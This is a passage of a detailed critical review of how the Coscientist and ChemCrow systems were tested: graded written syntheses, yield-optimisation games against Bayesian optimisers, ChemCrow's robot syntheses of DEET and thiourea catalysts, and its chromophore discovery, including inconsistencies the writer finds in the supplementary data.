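The palladium couplings tested Coscientist's chemistry on a single plate of reagents. For the *Nature* paper, Boiko and colleagues added wider tests that needed no laboratory. They graded written syntheses of seven compounds and had Coscientist pick reagents from a large library. They also had GPT-4 search for the best conditions for reactions whose yields other chemists had already measured. The preprint's main text includes none of these tests, only a few example plans.

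### Seven syntheses on paper

In one of the preprint's examples, the prompt was "Synthesize ibuprofen". The model found a web page with a route and correctly named the first step, a Friedel–Crafts reaction, which attaches a carbon group to a benzene ring. This step combines isobutylbenzene with acetic anhydride, using aluminium chloride as the catalyst. A single example like this shows that the model can produce a sound plan, but not how often it does.

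For the graded test, Boiko and colleagues asked several models for a detailed synthesis of acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, ibuprofen, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Most of these are compounds that students make in teaching laboratories. Nobody made any of them for the test, although some press reports gave the impression that Coscientist had produced painkillers. The grades ran from 1 to 5:

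- 5: a very detailed and chemically accurate procedure
- 4: a detailed and accurate description without the quantities
- 3: correct chemistry without a step-by-step procedure
- 2: an extremely vague or unworkable description
- 1: a wrong answer, or a failure to follow the instructions

Any grade below 3 counted as a failure, so the scale measures correctness at the low end and detail at the high end. This makes averages hard to interpret. A model that earns a 5 and a 1 on the same compound averages 3, the pass mark, even though one of its answers is wrong.

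Coscientist's Web Searcher, tested with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, could search the web. The other models answered from memory: two versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and Falcon-40B-Instruct, one of the best openly available models at the time. Among these, the GPT-4 versions did best, Claude came close, GPT-3.5 did much worse, and Falcon failed on most compounds.

None of the models without web access got ibuprofen right. GPT-4 was the only one to give a correct route to nitroaniline, and it did so only sometimes. Nitrating aniline directly, the seemingly obvious route, gives a mixture with very little of the product. Chemists usually protect the amino group with an acetyl group, nitrate the ring and then remove the acetyl group.

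The Web Searcher on GPT-4 earned full marks in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was also the only system to reach a 3 for ibuprofen, a score for correct chemistry without a procedure that a person or a robot could follow. On ethyl acetate and benzoic acid it scored lower than some models without web access. Boiko and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two compounds are so widespread. If so, their syntheses probably appeared often in the other models' training data, and a web search could add little beyond the risk of using a poor page.

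In the graded test, the Web Searcher did worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, mainly because the GPT-3.5 version didn't keep to the required output format. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues had reported no appreciable loss of quality with the cheaper model, based on a few examples.

This test measured one module and mostly rewarded retrieval, since a model could get a 5 by finding a published procedure and copying it accurately. Retrieval is useful, and chemists also look up a known compound before making it, but a high score is little evidence that a model can plan a synthesis when nobody has published a route. Boiko and colleagues expected access to reaction databases such as Reaxys and SciFinder to help most with multistep syntheses.

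They also concede that the grading "is inherently subjective" and that another grader might have given different marks. The people who built the system graded it, and the main text doesn't say whether they knew which model had written each answer. This matters little for a plainly wrong route to nitroaniline, but more for the distinction between "detailed" and "very detailed", which separates a 4 from a 5.

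### Choosing reagents from a library

To test Coscientist with a larger choice of molecules than the robot's plate offered, Boiko and colleagues gave it a database of structures written as SMILES strings and asked it to put together reactions of five common types. It could search the web and run code with RDKit, an open-source Python library for handling molecules.

The task is to turn a rule such as "a Suzuki reaction needs an aryl halide and a boronic acid" into a pattern that a program can match against thousands of molecules written as strings. The code describes an arrangement of atoms, such as a bromine attached to an aromatic carbon, and RDKit finds every molecule that contains it. The matching is reliable, but the reaction can still go wrong because a molecule with both a bromine and a boronic acid fits either role and could react with itself.

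In the main text, Boiko and colleagues say only that the outcome depended on the reaction and the run, and they refer readers to their code repository for details. The test therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4 could sometimes write a suitable filter. A chemist would still have to check the selection before ordering anything.

### A game with known yields

The couplings could not show whether GPT-4 could learn from results, so Boiko and colleagues tested this with two datasets from 2018 that list a yield for every combination of a set of conditions. Perera and colleagues had run Suzuki reactions with different ligands, bases and solvents. Abigail Doyle's group had run Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which use palladium to attach a nitrogen atom to an aromatic ring, with different ligands, bases and additives. Because the tables were complete, a program could look up the yield of any experiment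 the model proposed.

On each turn, GPT-4 chose a set of conditions, gave a chemical reason for the choice and commented on the previous result. It had to write its choice in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The program then returned the yield, or an error message if it couldn't read the answer. The game lasted at most 20 turns, enough to try 5.2 per cent of the Suzuki combinations and 6.9 per cent of the Buchwald–Hartwig ones.

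Judging by the second percentage, GPT-4 was searching for the best conditions for a fixed pair of starting materials, as a chemist who needs a particular product would. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Gomes's group, lists 3 bases, 4 ligands and 24 additives in Doyle's data. That makes 288 combinations for each aryl halide, and 20 is 6.9 per cent of 288.

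Boiko and colleagues scored each turn by its normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (maximum yield − average yield)

The average and maximum yields are calculated over all the combinations of conditions. The best conditions score 1, an average result scores 0, and anything worse is negative. A player choosing at random would average about 0 over many turns. The normalised maximum advantage is the player's best score so far. If the average yield is 40 per cent and the maximum is 90, a player whose first three choices yield 50, 30 and 80 per cent scores 0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, and the normalised maximum advantage after each turn is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

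| Turn | Yield | Normalised advantage | Running maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 30% | (30 − 40) ÷ 50 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 80% | (80 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

On the first turn the two scores are equal and reflect what the player knew before seeing any data. After that, the running maximum tracks the best conditions found, which are what a chemist would take away from the work. But it also rises for a player who learns nothing. Twenty random choices from 288 combinations have about a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 14. A rising running maximum is therefore evidence of skill only if it rises faster than another player's over the same number of turns.

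### How GPT-4 played

Boiko and colleagues used the Suzuki data to compare GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with ten yields from random combinations in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 alone. GPT-4 sometimes made poor first guesses without the ten yields but never with them. Both versions of GPT-4 ended with the same best yield, and their rates of improvement did not differ significantly. This is plausible, because by the tenth turn GPT-4 alone had gathered about as many results of its own.

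GPT-3.5 produced very few data points because it often failed to write valid JSON, so its poor results reflect its formatting errors more than its ability in chemistry.

GPT-4's normalised advantage rose as the game went on. This is better evidence of learning than the running maximum, because a random player's normalised advantage would stay flat. Improving doesn't require much knowledge of chemistry, though, since a player who kept the best conditions so far and changed one ingredient at a time would probably improve as well.

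On the Buchwald–Hartwig data, GPT-4 did about equally well in the game whether it was given compound names or SMILES strings. In some turns it commented sensibly on a compound's electronic properties from the string alone. The main text mentions no web searches during the game, so the result reflects GPT-4's abilities more than Coscientist's tools.

The remaining baseline was Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and predicts a yield, with an uncertainty, for every untried combination. A formula then picks the next experiment by weighing high predicted yield against high uncertainty, and the cycle repeats. *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2023) describes a method in which a language model supplies the predictions and uncertainties for such an optimiser. Boiko and colleagues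 instead let GPT-4 choose the experiments itself.

Both GPT-4 versions beat the Bayesian optimiser on both scores. The optimiser's normalised advantage stayed near zero throughout the game, and changing the number of starting results did not help. Boiko and colleagues caution that this may come from a greater emphasis on exploring, and they recommend using the running maximum for the comparison. Even so, an optimiser whose choices are still average after so many results is making little use of its data. Chemists had used such optimisers successfully before 2023, sometimes with robots, so this one was probably a weak baseline.

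The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that language models should be compared with strong, purpose-built optimisers, not just random search or manual trial and error. Later work from Gomes's group gave some support to the suspicion about the 2023 baseline. MacKnight and colleagues ran Bayesian optimisation with the same software package, Atlas, and it performed strongly on Perera's Suzuki yields. In this later game, however, the player also chose the starting materials.

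### Had GPT-4 seen the yields before?

Both datasets had been public for about three years by GPT-4's training cutoff. Boiko and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4 was trained on them, but argue that its first guesses would have been better if it had been.

That is a good answer to the worry that GPT-4 had memorised the best row of the table and simply played it. It is a weaker answer to the worry that GPT-4 had read, in the original papers or later ones, which ligands tended to do well. Such knowledge might not produce a good first choice every time but could still steer later choices. The test with SMILES strings doesn't rule this out either, because a string identifies a compound as surely as its name does.

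The source of the model's knowledge matters to a chemist who wants to use it, because general knowledge of which ligands suit which halides would help with a new reaction, but having memorized these tables would not.

In newer work, MacKnight and colleagues found that their models did well on amide couplings (reactions that join an acid to an amine) published too recently to be a likely part of the training data. This is fair evidence that the models had not memorised the results, although amide coupling is among the most familiar reactions in medicinal chemistry. The models struggled more with Chan–Lam couplings, a less studied copper-catalysed reaction. Several improved when the prompt included the whole paper on those reactions, so seeing the 2018 papers during training could have helped GPT-4 too.

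A more direct check is to disguise the compounds. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, gave five newer models the same optimisation problems in three forms. The first used the real names, the second used labels such as "ligand_1" but kept properties such as size and charge, and the third removed the chemistry and presented the options as kinds of car, animal or tree. The models often did about as well with labels as with real names, which suggests they relied on the chemical properties more than on recalling particular compounds.

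But Akke and colleagues had already taken precautions. They dropped a dataset on perovskites, a family of crystalline materials, from their main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. They also passed over the Suzuki reaction, which the models "appeared to know well". Their models are years newer than GPT-4, so the check cannot show what GPT-4 had memorised in 2023.

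### Later contests with statistical optimisers

The 2025 study from Gomes's group was much larger than the original game. MacKnight and colleagues tested 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI against six versions of Bayesian optimisation and against random choice. They used six datasets, including the original two, and ran each method 20 times with 20 experiments per run.

On the five datasets with a single goal, the best language models generally matched or beat the Bayesian methods, and they were clearly ahead on the Buchwald–Hartwig data. One of the two Suzuki datasets was too easy to show differences between the methods, because even random choice came close to 100 per cent conversion. Bayesian optimisation still did better on the Chan–Lam data, where the player had to raise the yield of one product while holding down another. Some language models also wasted turns by proposing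 experiments they had already tried.

Akke and colleagues reached a less favourable result with models that included GPT-5.4. They mostly compared the models with optimisers that earlier papers had tuned to each dataset, and replaced several of these with a stronger one. Across seven datasets, no arrangement of the language models matched the best optimiser on average, although the models won on two datasets. Knowing the chemistry helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the uncertainty range included no benefit. It could also do harm, as when GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that worked best in one dataset. The two studies used different datasets, but the strength of the optimisers probably explains part of the disagreement.

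MacKnight and colleagues found that language models explored more than Bayesian optimisers, while Akke and colleagues found that they stayed close to experiments they had already seen. Both findings could be right, because the two groups defined exploration differently. MacKnight's group measured how evenly a run used the options for each ingredient, while Akke's group counted how many ingredients changed between a new proposal and the earlier ones. A player who tries every ligand in turn and leaves everything else alone uses many options, but each proposal differs from the earlier ones by only one ingredient.

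*CARE* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. GPT-5.4 writes a program that ranks the untried experiments, while a conventional numerical method proposes a default choice. A fixed rule then decides whether the program's top-ranked experiment should replace the default. On eight tasks, five of them from Doyle's data, this combination came closer to the best possible result after 15 experiments than any optimiser Liu and colleagues compared it with. The rule replaced the default in only 52 of 300 decisions on one task and 36 of 300 on another. Results were worse when the program chose alone.

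These contests all replay finished experiments, as the 2023 game did, so no reagent runs out and no reaction fails for a reason outside the table. Most of the reactions are also well known. *RxnOptBench* (2026) addresses this with questions that researchers in Shanghai built from 232 chemistry papers published in 2025. Each question lists conditions that the chemists tried, and the model has to pick the best. As in the first move of the yield game, the model has only prior knowledge to go on.

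The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best complete set of conditions 36.8 per cent of the time, against 17.8 per cent for random choice. When only one ingredient or setting varied, it scored 48.6 per cent against 36.5. Recent papers make memorisation less likely but don't rule it out, so these scores may slightly overstate the models' ability. In some questions the researchers added two to five results from the same table, always leaving out the best one. The models then did measurably better, much as GPT-4 had started better with ten yields in its prompt.

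## ChemCrow's four syntheses on IBM's robot

In the yield game, GPT-4 had to choose a reaction's ingredients itself. ChemCrow instead connected GPT-4 to IBM's specialised chemistry models, which planned the reactions, and to RoboRXN, the machine that ran them. Bran and colleagues report that ChemCrow made four known compounds this way: the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts named after the chemists Schreiner, Takemoto and Ricci.

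### The tools

ChemCrow repeats its cycle of Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation until GPT-4 writes a final answer. Bran and colleagues took this cycle from two earlier designs, ReAct and MRKL, and built the program with LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other software. They ran GPT-4 at a low temperature of 0.1, which should have made ChemCrow's decisions vary less between runs than Coscientist's.

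The tools fall into four groups:

| Group | What the tools do |
|---|---|
| General | Search the web; search scientific papers; run Python code; put a question to the user |
| Molecules | Turn a name into SMILES; find a registry number; find a price; compare two molecules; make a small change to a molecule; check for patents; list the reactive groups; calculate the weight |
| Safety | Check for controlled chemicals; check for explosives; summarise the hazards |
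| Reactions | Name a reaction; predict its product; plan a synthesis; run a synthesis on RoboRXN |

That makes 19, but Bran and colleagues count 18 and don't explain the difference. They may have left out the question to the user, the only entry that isn't software.

Many of the tools are simple wrappers around existing programs or databases. The name tool first searches ChemSpace, a commercial catalogue of chemicals. If that fails, it tries the public database PubChem, then OPSIN, a program that uses rules to work out a structure from a systematic name. The literature tool finds passages by comparing embeddings, as Coscientist did with the Opentrons manual, but it searches scientific papers and can read PDFs, which Coscientist's web search discarded. A developer can add another tool by writing a function and a few sentences about its use.

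The four syntheses used only a few of these tools. The safety tools were among them, because ChemCrow automatically checks the target whenever a user asks for a synthesis.

### From "an insect repellent" to a launch

The user asked ChemCrow to "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent", without naming a compound. According to the October 2023 preprint by Bran and colleagues, ChemCrow first searched the literature or the web for such requests. For this one, GPT-4 chose DEET, the active ingredient of many insect sprays.

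GPT-4 then needed the structure as a SMILES string, the only format in which IBM's models accept molecules, and the name tool supplies it. One SMILES string for DEET is CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1. It describes a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups, joined to a benzene ring through a carbon atom that is double-bonded to oxygen. The ring also carries a methyl group.

GPT-4 passed that string to the planning tool, which sends the structure to IBM's models and returns a route and a procedure. The route that reached the robot has a single step, which joins diethylamine to 3-methylbenzoyl chloride. Diethylamine supplies the nitrogen and its two ethyl groups, and the chloride supplies the rest of the molecule.

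GPT-4's last call was to the tool that runs a synthesis. The tool takes a target molecule and, according to Bran and colleagues, requests a plan from IBM's models, obtains the list of operations for the robot and fixes any problems the platform reports. GPT-4 therefore doesn't write the robot's program, unlike Coscientist's Planner, which wrote one for the OT-2. It also doesn't have to pass on the procedure it has just read.

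The tool asks the user for permission before the robot starts. Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow "autonomously ran" the syntheses, which is accurate for the steps between the user's request and this question. They do not say what the user saw at that point or whether a user ever refused. A chemist who saw the whole procedure could have caught a bad one, but the target's name alone would have given a user little basis for refusing.

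### What IBM's models did and what GPT-4 did

The planning tool uses the two IBM networks behind RoboRXN. One plans the route and the other lists the operations, including the solvent, any additives and the conditions. A language model then rewrites these operations as ordinary sentences so that GPT-4 can read them.

Philippe Schwaller of EPFL, the last author of the ChemCrow paper, was also the first author of the 2019 paper on the reaction model and a co-author of the paper on the operations model, both written with IBM's Teodoro Laino.

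GPT-4 interpreted the request, chose a compound where the user had not named one, and called the tools in a sensible order. An example in the supplement suggests how it would have done without IBM's planner. Bran and colleagues asked GPT-4 alone for a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, a molecule in which two neighbouring carbons of a six-membered ring each carry a nitrogen atom. It wrote a six-step plan that began with a ring carrying one nitrogen and one oxygen, and no later step put the second nitrogen in the right place. It also proposed needlessly adding and removing protecting groups. ChemCrow, with the planner, gave the correct single step.

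GPT-4 could also misread a correct answer from a tool. Bran and colleagues tested ChemCrow's repeatability by asking it five times to predict what happens when hydrogen adds to 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene, a benzene ring with a carbon–carbon triple bond attached, over two different palladium catalysts. The milder catalyst turns the triple bond into a double bond, and the stronger one turns it into a single bond. IBM's prediction model returned the right products every time. For the stronger catalyst it gave CCc1ccc(Cl)cc1, in which the first two carbons are joined by a single bond. In two of the five runs, GPT-4 still described this molecule as a *trans*-alkene, which has a double bond, and explained the difference between the catalysts wrongly.

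All five answers also called the other product a *cis*-alkene. This is wrong too, because a double bond with two hydrogens on one end has no *cis* or *trans* form. Bran and colleagues do not count this as an error. Neither mistake would have spoiled a synthesis, since the robot tool works from the string, not from GPT-4's description of it. But the mistakes suggest that the chemical reliability of the four syntheses came from IBM's models.

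### Procedures the robot would not accept

IBM's operations model learned from procedures that chemists wrote for their own benches, and it proposes some steps that RoboRXN can't carry out. The platform checks each list of operations before a run and returns any errors. Bran and colleagues mention two typical ones, "not enough solvent" and "invalid purify action". Normally a person corrects the list and resubmits it.

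In ChemCrow, a language model does this inside the robot tool. It receives the platform's errors and warnings, changes the list, for instance by increasing the amount of solvent, and resubmits it until the platform accepts it. In the October preprint, Bran and colleagues call this function ActionCleaner. The repair resembles Coscientist's correction of the heater–shaker command, and success again meant only that the machine no longer reported errors.

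The supplement allows a rough reconstruction of one such repair. For Takemoto's catalyst, Bran and colleagues print a written plan from ChemCrow next to GPT-4's flawed one. ChemCrow's plan is to combine 0.3 millimoles of one ingredient with 0.5 millimoles of the other in 0.2 millilitres of the solvent tetrahydrofuran (THF), stir the mixture at 25 °C for 24 hours, and then concentrate and purify it. The robot's procedure has the same temperature and time and, going by its volumes, the same amounts of the two ingredients, but it adds 14.7 millilitres of THF and leaves out the concentrating and purifying steps.

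This closely matches the two typical errors. All four runs put at least 15 millilitres of liquid into a 100-millilitre reactor, so the machine probably needs about that much. The purification step may have disappeared because the platform rejected it, but Bran and colleagues do not say so, and the robot may have started from a slightly different plan.

If the reconstruction is right, the repair changed the chemistry as well as the format. Two molecules have to meet for this reaction to happen, so using more than seventy times the solvent makes it more than seventy times slower. Twenty-four hours in the reactor would advance the reaction about as far as twenty minutes under the written plan. The ingredients react readily, so it may have finished anyway. The platform's check could not establish whether it did, because the check covers only what the machine can do.

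Bran and colleagues write that the repair removes the need for human intervention and eases concerns about laboratory safety. It does remove the need for intervention when the platform can detect the error. The safety claim is harder to accept, since a procedure can stay within the machine's volume limits and still be a poor or dangerous reaction. The separate safety tools look up the hazards of a molecule, not those of a procedure.

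### What went into the reactors

The three catalysts are thioureas, molecules in which a carbon atom is double-bonded to sulphur and also bonded to two nitrogens. They contain no metal and speed up reactions by holding on to one of the reactants through the hydrogens on their nitrogens. A chemist can make one in a single step by mixing an amine with an isothiocyanate, a molecule that ends in a nitrogen–carbon–sulphur group. The two add together and leave no by-product.

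All three syntheses used the same isothiocyanate, a benzene ring with two trifluoromethyl groups, and only the amine changed. The four successes therefore cover two kinds of chemistry, both of them easy: one amide formation and one addition carried out three times with different partners. Bran and colleagues give the conditions and results in the supplement:

| Product | What the isothiocyanate or acid chloride reacted with | Conditions | Mass expected | Mass found |
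|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEET | Diethylamine | Dichloromethane, 25 °C, 1 hour | 192 | 192.14 |
| Schreiner's catalyst | 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline | THF, 60 °C, 1 hour | 501 | 501.02 |
| Takemoto's catalyst | *trans*-N,N-dimethylcyclohexane-1,2-diamine | THF, 25 °C, 24 hours | 413 | 413.14 |
| Ricci's catalyst | (1R,2S)-1-amino-2-indanol | THF, 25 °C, 24 hours | 421 | 421.08 |

Each run began with an empty steel reactor, which the machine evacuated and flushed with nitrogen three times to remove air and moisture. Most of the ingredients were added as liquids. The amine for Ricci's catalyst was added as 223.8 milligrams of solid in a sealed glass ampoule, which broke when the machine raised the pressure. Bran and colleagues don't say who weighed the solid or prepared the solutions of known strength, but a person almost certainly did.

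For DEET, the procedure continued with water and more dichloromethane, which separate the product from salts. The thiourea mixtures skipped this step, and a 0.3-millilitre sample of each was diluted tenfold, filtered and analysed by liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry. None of ChemCrow's tools can interpret data from that instrument, and its robot tool had already finished when the run launched, so people most likely interpreted the results. Like Coscientist in its coupling reactions, ChemCrow never had to respond to a disappointing outcome.

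The masses are good evidence that each product formed, because every reactor held two known ingredients that react in a well-known way and could form hardly anything else with the same mass. The request for Schreiner's catalyst was well suited to a search. One of the user's prompts asked for a thiourea catalyst that accelerates the Diels–Alder reaction, in which two molecules join to form a six-membered ring, and the original papers on Schreiner's thiourea are about exactly that. The experimental section describes no Diels–Alder reaction using the product, so it doesn't show that the product worked as a catalyst.

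### Amounts that do not add up

Several numbers in the supplement contradict each other. For Schreiner's catalyst, Bran and colleagues list 0.4 millilitres of a 1 molar isothiocyanate solution as 4 millimoles. A 1 molar solution contains one mole per litre, so 0.4 millilitres contains 0.4 millimoles, a tenth of the stated amount. The same error appears in the entries for the aniline, listed as 0.3 millilitres and 3 millimoles, and for both ingredients of Takemoto's catalyst. The figures for Ricci's catalyst are consistent.

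The stated volumes are probably right and the stated millimoles wrong, because ChemCrow's written plan for Takemoto's catalyst calls for 0.3 and 0.5 millimoles, the amounts those volumes contain. If the volumes are right, the synthesis of Schreiner's catalyst could have produced at most about 150 milligrams, rather than the 1.5 grams that the stated millimoles would allow.

The DEET procedure has a different mismatch. The supplement lists the diethylamine as 0.3 millilitres and 4.1 millimoles, but 0.3 millilitres of the pure liquid contains about 2.9 millimoles. Someone or some program may have confused millilitres with grams, since 0.3 grams is 4.1 millimoles. The amount matters because the reaction releases hydrogen chloride, which ties up one molecule of amine for every molecule of DEET that forms. Chemists usually add a second base or plenty of extra amine to compensate, but the procedure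 lists neither. With 3.2 millimoles of acid chloride in the reactor, the yield would probably have stopped at about 45 per cent with 2.9 millimoles of amine, or 64 per cent with 4.1.

The mass reported for Takemoto's catalyst is also odd. The instrument detects a molecule after it has picked up a proton, which makes it one unit heavier, and Bran and colleagues label all four masses as protonated. The catalyst weighs 413.14 on its own, so its signal should be at 414.14, but the supplement lists 413.14 as the mass found. The other three masses are correct for the protonated molecules. The instrument's software may have subtracted the proton, or someone may have written down the wrong number.

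These errors don't suggest that the syntheses failed, and a careful reader could guess most of the intended values. But they would stop anyone from calculating a yield from the paper, and Bran and colleagues don't give one. Neither the article nor the experimental section reports how much of each of the four products the group isolated or how pure it was. The group also didn't compare the products with pure samples, whereas the *Nature* paper on Coscientist did so for its couplings. The same supplement does describe purification and nuclear magnetic resonance spectra for a dye that the group also made, so custom doesn't explain the omission.

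Bran and colleagues also don't establish which mirror-image form of Takemoto's catalyst they made. Chemists use the catalyst to make one of two mirror-image forms of a product, which works only if the catalyst is mostly one form. They name the catalyst they made as the (1R,2R) form but describe the starting amine only as *trans*, which covers both mirror images. They may well have bought the correct amine. However, a mass spectrometer gives the same result for both forms, so the reported measurement could not have revealed a mistake.

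### When the robot entered the paper

The first ChemCrow preprint, of April 2023, described 13 tools and reported no synthesis on a robot. Bran and colleagues counted 18 tools in the revised preprint of 2 October 2023, which added the robot tool, the four executed syntheses and the two IBM co-authors, Oliver Schilter (also at EPFL) and Carlo Baldassari.

In the spring of 2023, only the Coscientist paper reported a reaction that a language model had started. Commentators who wrote about ChemCrow at that time were discussing a program that planned syntheses and looked things up. By October, ChemCrow could also start syntheses on IBM's robot, with help from IBM, much as Emerald had helped Boiko's group with its cloud laboratory.

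In the May 2024 journal version, but not in the October preprint, Bran and colleagues concede that anyone with access could use the tools individually "with likely the same result". They add that ChemCrow's contribution was to automate the use of the tools.

A chemist who wanted DEET could have looked up its structure, entered it on IBM's website and received the same kind of route from the same models. The chemist would also have had to correct the rejected procedures, and this is where ChemCrow most clearly replaced a person. Bran and colleagues argue that many experimental chemists lack the computing skills to combine such tools, and for them a single interface in plain English could be very useful. How useful it was in these four cases is unknown, because nobody timed a chemist doing the same tasks on the website or counted how many corrections the procedures needed.

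Outsiders could not easily find out, because RoboRXN is IBM's own platform and the open-source version of ChemCrow that accompanied the October preprint had only ten of the tools.

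## ChemCrow's new dye and how chemists graded its answers

The compounds that ChemCrow made on IBM's robot had all been known for years. To show that the system could also help find a new one, Bran and colleagues used it to look for a chromophore, a molecule that absorbs light of particular wavelengths. For a broader test, they had four chemists grade the answers that ChemCrow and GPT-4 alone gave to a set of written tasks.

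### Choosing one of 35 molecules

A user gave ChemCrow a public dataset of 20,247 combinations of a chromophore and a solvent, with measured properties for each, and asked it to clean the data, train a random forest on them and suggest a new molecule that would absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts molecules by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average value of the known molecules in the same group. Training a random forest is routine in data analysis, and GPT-4 could write the code for it with ChemCrow's Python tool.

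As instructed, ChemCrow reported the root mean squared error of the predictions, which was 37 nanometres. This is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and measured values. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the predictions fall within 37 nanometres of the measured value.

ChemCrow had to choose from a pool of 35 molecules, which Bran and colleagues do not credit it with creating. A program applied 50 reaction rules from medicinal chemistry to the starting materials in stock at the robot's laboratory. A filter removed every product that already appeared in patents or in PubChem. IBM's planner then had to find a route to each remaining molecule from chemicals in the laboratory. These steps ensured, before ChemCrow made its choice, that the molecule would be new and that someone could probably make it.

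### A miss of 33 nanometres

The chosen molecule absorbed most strongly at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target. Bran and colleagues call this "approximately the desired property", which is fair given the random forest's typical error of 37 nanometres.

The error of 37 nanometres may be too low an estimate for a new molecule, though. The dataset lists the same chromophore in several solvents. If a chromophore in the test data also appeared in the training data in another solvent, the forest only had to adjust a known value slightly. Bran and colleagues do not say how ChemCrow divided the data into training and test sets.

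The ChemCrow paper lists the three molecules in the dataset that most resemble the new dye, as measured by Tanimoto similarity. This is the number of structural fragments that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Identical molecules normally score 1.

| Guess for the new molecule | Wavelength (nm) | Similarity to the new molecule | Distance from the measured 336 nm |
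|---|---|---|---|
| Target given to ChemCrow | 369 | – | 33 |
| Most similar known molecule | 347 | 0.385 | 11 |
| Second most similar | 351 | 0.380 | 15 |
| Third most similar | 415 | 0.373 | 79 |

Assuming that the new molecule would absorb like its closest known relative would have given a better prediction than the forest's. Assuming that it would absorb like the third relative would have given a much worse one, and all three relatives are about equally similar to the new molecule, so this comparison doesn't prove the forest useless. None of the three is very similar to the new molecule, so the forest was predicting well away from its data. Its predictions are always averages of known values, and the average of these three is 371.

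The result is also less surprising than the word "discovery" suggests. The molecule's core is stilbene, two benzene rings joined through a carbon–carbon double bond. Stilbenes absorb in the near ultraviolet, which is why manufacturers have long used them as optical brighteners in washing powder, and a chemist would have expected this one to absorb somewhere in that region. The compound is therefore probably white or pale, so "dye" is a loose name for it.

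Bran and colleagues made only one of the 35 candidates. To show that the random forest model could rank the candidates, they would have had to make several, including some it predicted would absorb far from 369 nanometres.

### A flask and a silica column

The supplement makes it fairly clear that the robot did not make the chromophore. Bran and colleagues report that DEET and the three catalysts were made in a steel reactor that the robot flushed with nitrogen, but for the chromophore they describe round-bottom flasks and two reactions, each followed by a purification.

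The first reaction was a Suzuki coupling, which ran in acetonitrile and water at 90 °C for two hours and twenty minutes. The second was a Heck reaction, which uses palladium to attach an aromatic ring to a double bond. It took four hours at the boiling point of acetonitrile. After each step, someone extracted the mixture, dried it and separated the product on a silica column, a glass tube of fine powder that different compounds wash through at different speeds. Bran and colleagues don't name who did this work, but it was almost certainly a chemist at a bench. Accordingly, they write in the abstract that ChemCrow "planned and executed" the four robot syntheses but only "guided the discovery" of the chromophore.

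The hand-made product is the best characterised of the five. Bran and colleagues give nuclear magnetic resonance data for it, and the number of hydrogens in the spectrum matches the structure. The mass they found, 422.1418, is an excellent match for the 422.142 expected from the most common isotopes, which this kind of instrument picks out. Their own calculated value, 422.5159, is higher because they used average atomic weights.

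They give no yield here either. The second step started from 60.1 milligrams of the intermediate, so if it all came from the one batch described, the first step's yield was at least 24 per cent.

### Fourteen tasks

Bran and colleagues developed the 14 written tasks with expert chemists and gave each one to ChemCrow and to GPT-4 without tools. More than half were synthesis tasks, with targets such as aspirin and the Parkinson's drug safinamide. Others involved proposing a new catalyst, explaining a reaction mechanism or predicting whether a reaction would work. The targets included DEET and the Takemoto and Ricci catalysts, which the robot also synthesized.

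Some tasks had several parts that depended on each other. One asked for a molecule similar to paracetamol but without its methylamide group, then for that molecule's price, and then for a synthesis if it cost more than 200 dollars or was not for sale.

In the first preprint, a user asked ChemCrow whether it was cheaper to make atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, or to buy it. ChemCrow's answer contained a mistake that a grader could easily miss. It found a last step that starts from a protected form of the drug, then looked up prices of 9 dollars for 250 milligrams of that compound, 63 for a bottle of solvent and 19 for an acid, for a total of 91 dollars. It compared that total with the 6-dollar price of one milligram of atorvastatin, without adjusting for the difference in quantity, and advised buying the drug.

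Bran and colleagues give this as an example of the system's limitations. Every tool worked and the arithmetic was correct, but GPT-4 did not notice that it was comparing unequal amounts. At those prices, the advice was badly wrong for anyone who needed more than a few milligrams. The 250 milligrams of starting material could make up to 227 milligrams of the drug, and buying that much would cost about 1,360 dollars at the price ChemCrow found.

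### How the four chemists marked the answers

The panel graded each answer on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully it completed the task. They also said which of the two answers they preferred. To hide which system had written each answer, Bran and colleagues shuffled the order and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's output as an ordinary assistant's reply, without the log of thoughts and actions.

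These precautions are sensible, but a chemist could still have guessed which system wrote each answer. ChemCrow's plan for Takemoto's catalyst is a short list of quantities and operations in the style of IBM's procedures, while GPT-4's is a long sequence of steps in prose. The panel also graded ChemCrow's answer after a language model had rewritten it, which could have improved it or introduced mistakes.

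The evaluation sheet was another source of uncertainty. When an answer gave a molecule as a name or a SMILES string, Bran and colleagues used the program OPSIN to turn it into a drawing. Some of GPT-4's names did not match the reactions around them, so the group had to infer the intended molecule, and they acknowledge that some cases had more than one possible reading. GPT-4's grades therefore depended partly on the group's interpretations.

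### The scores

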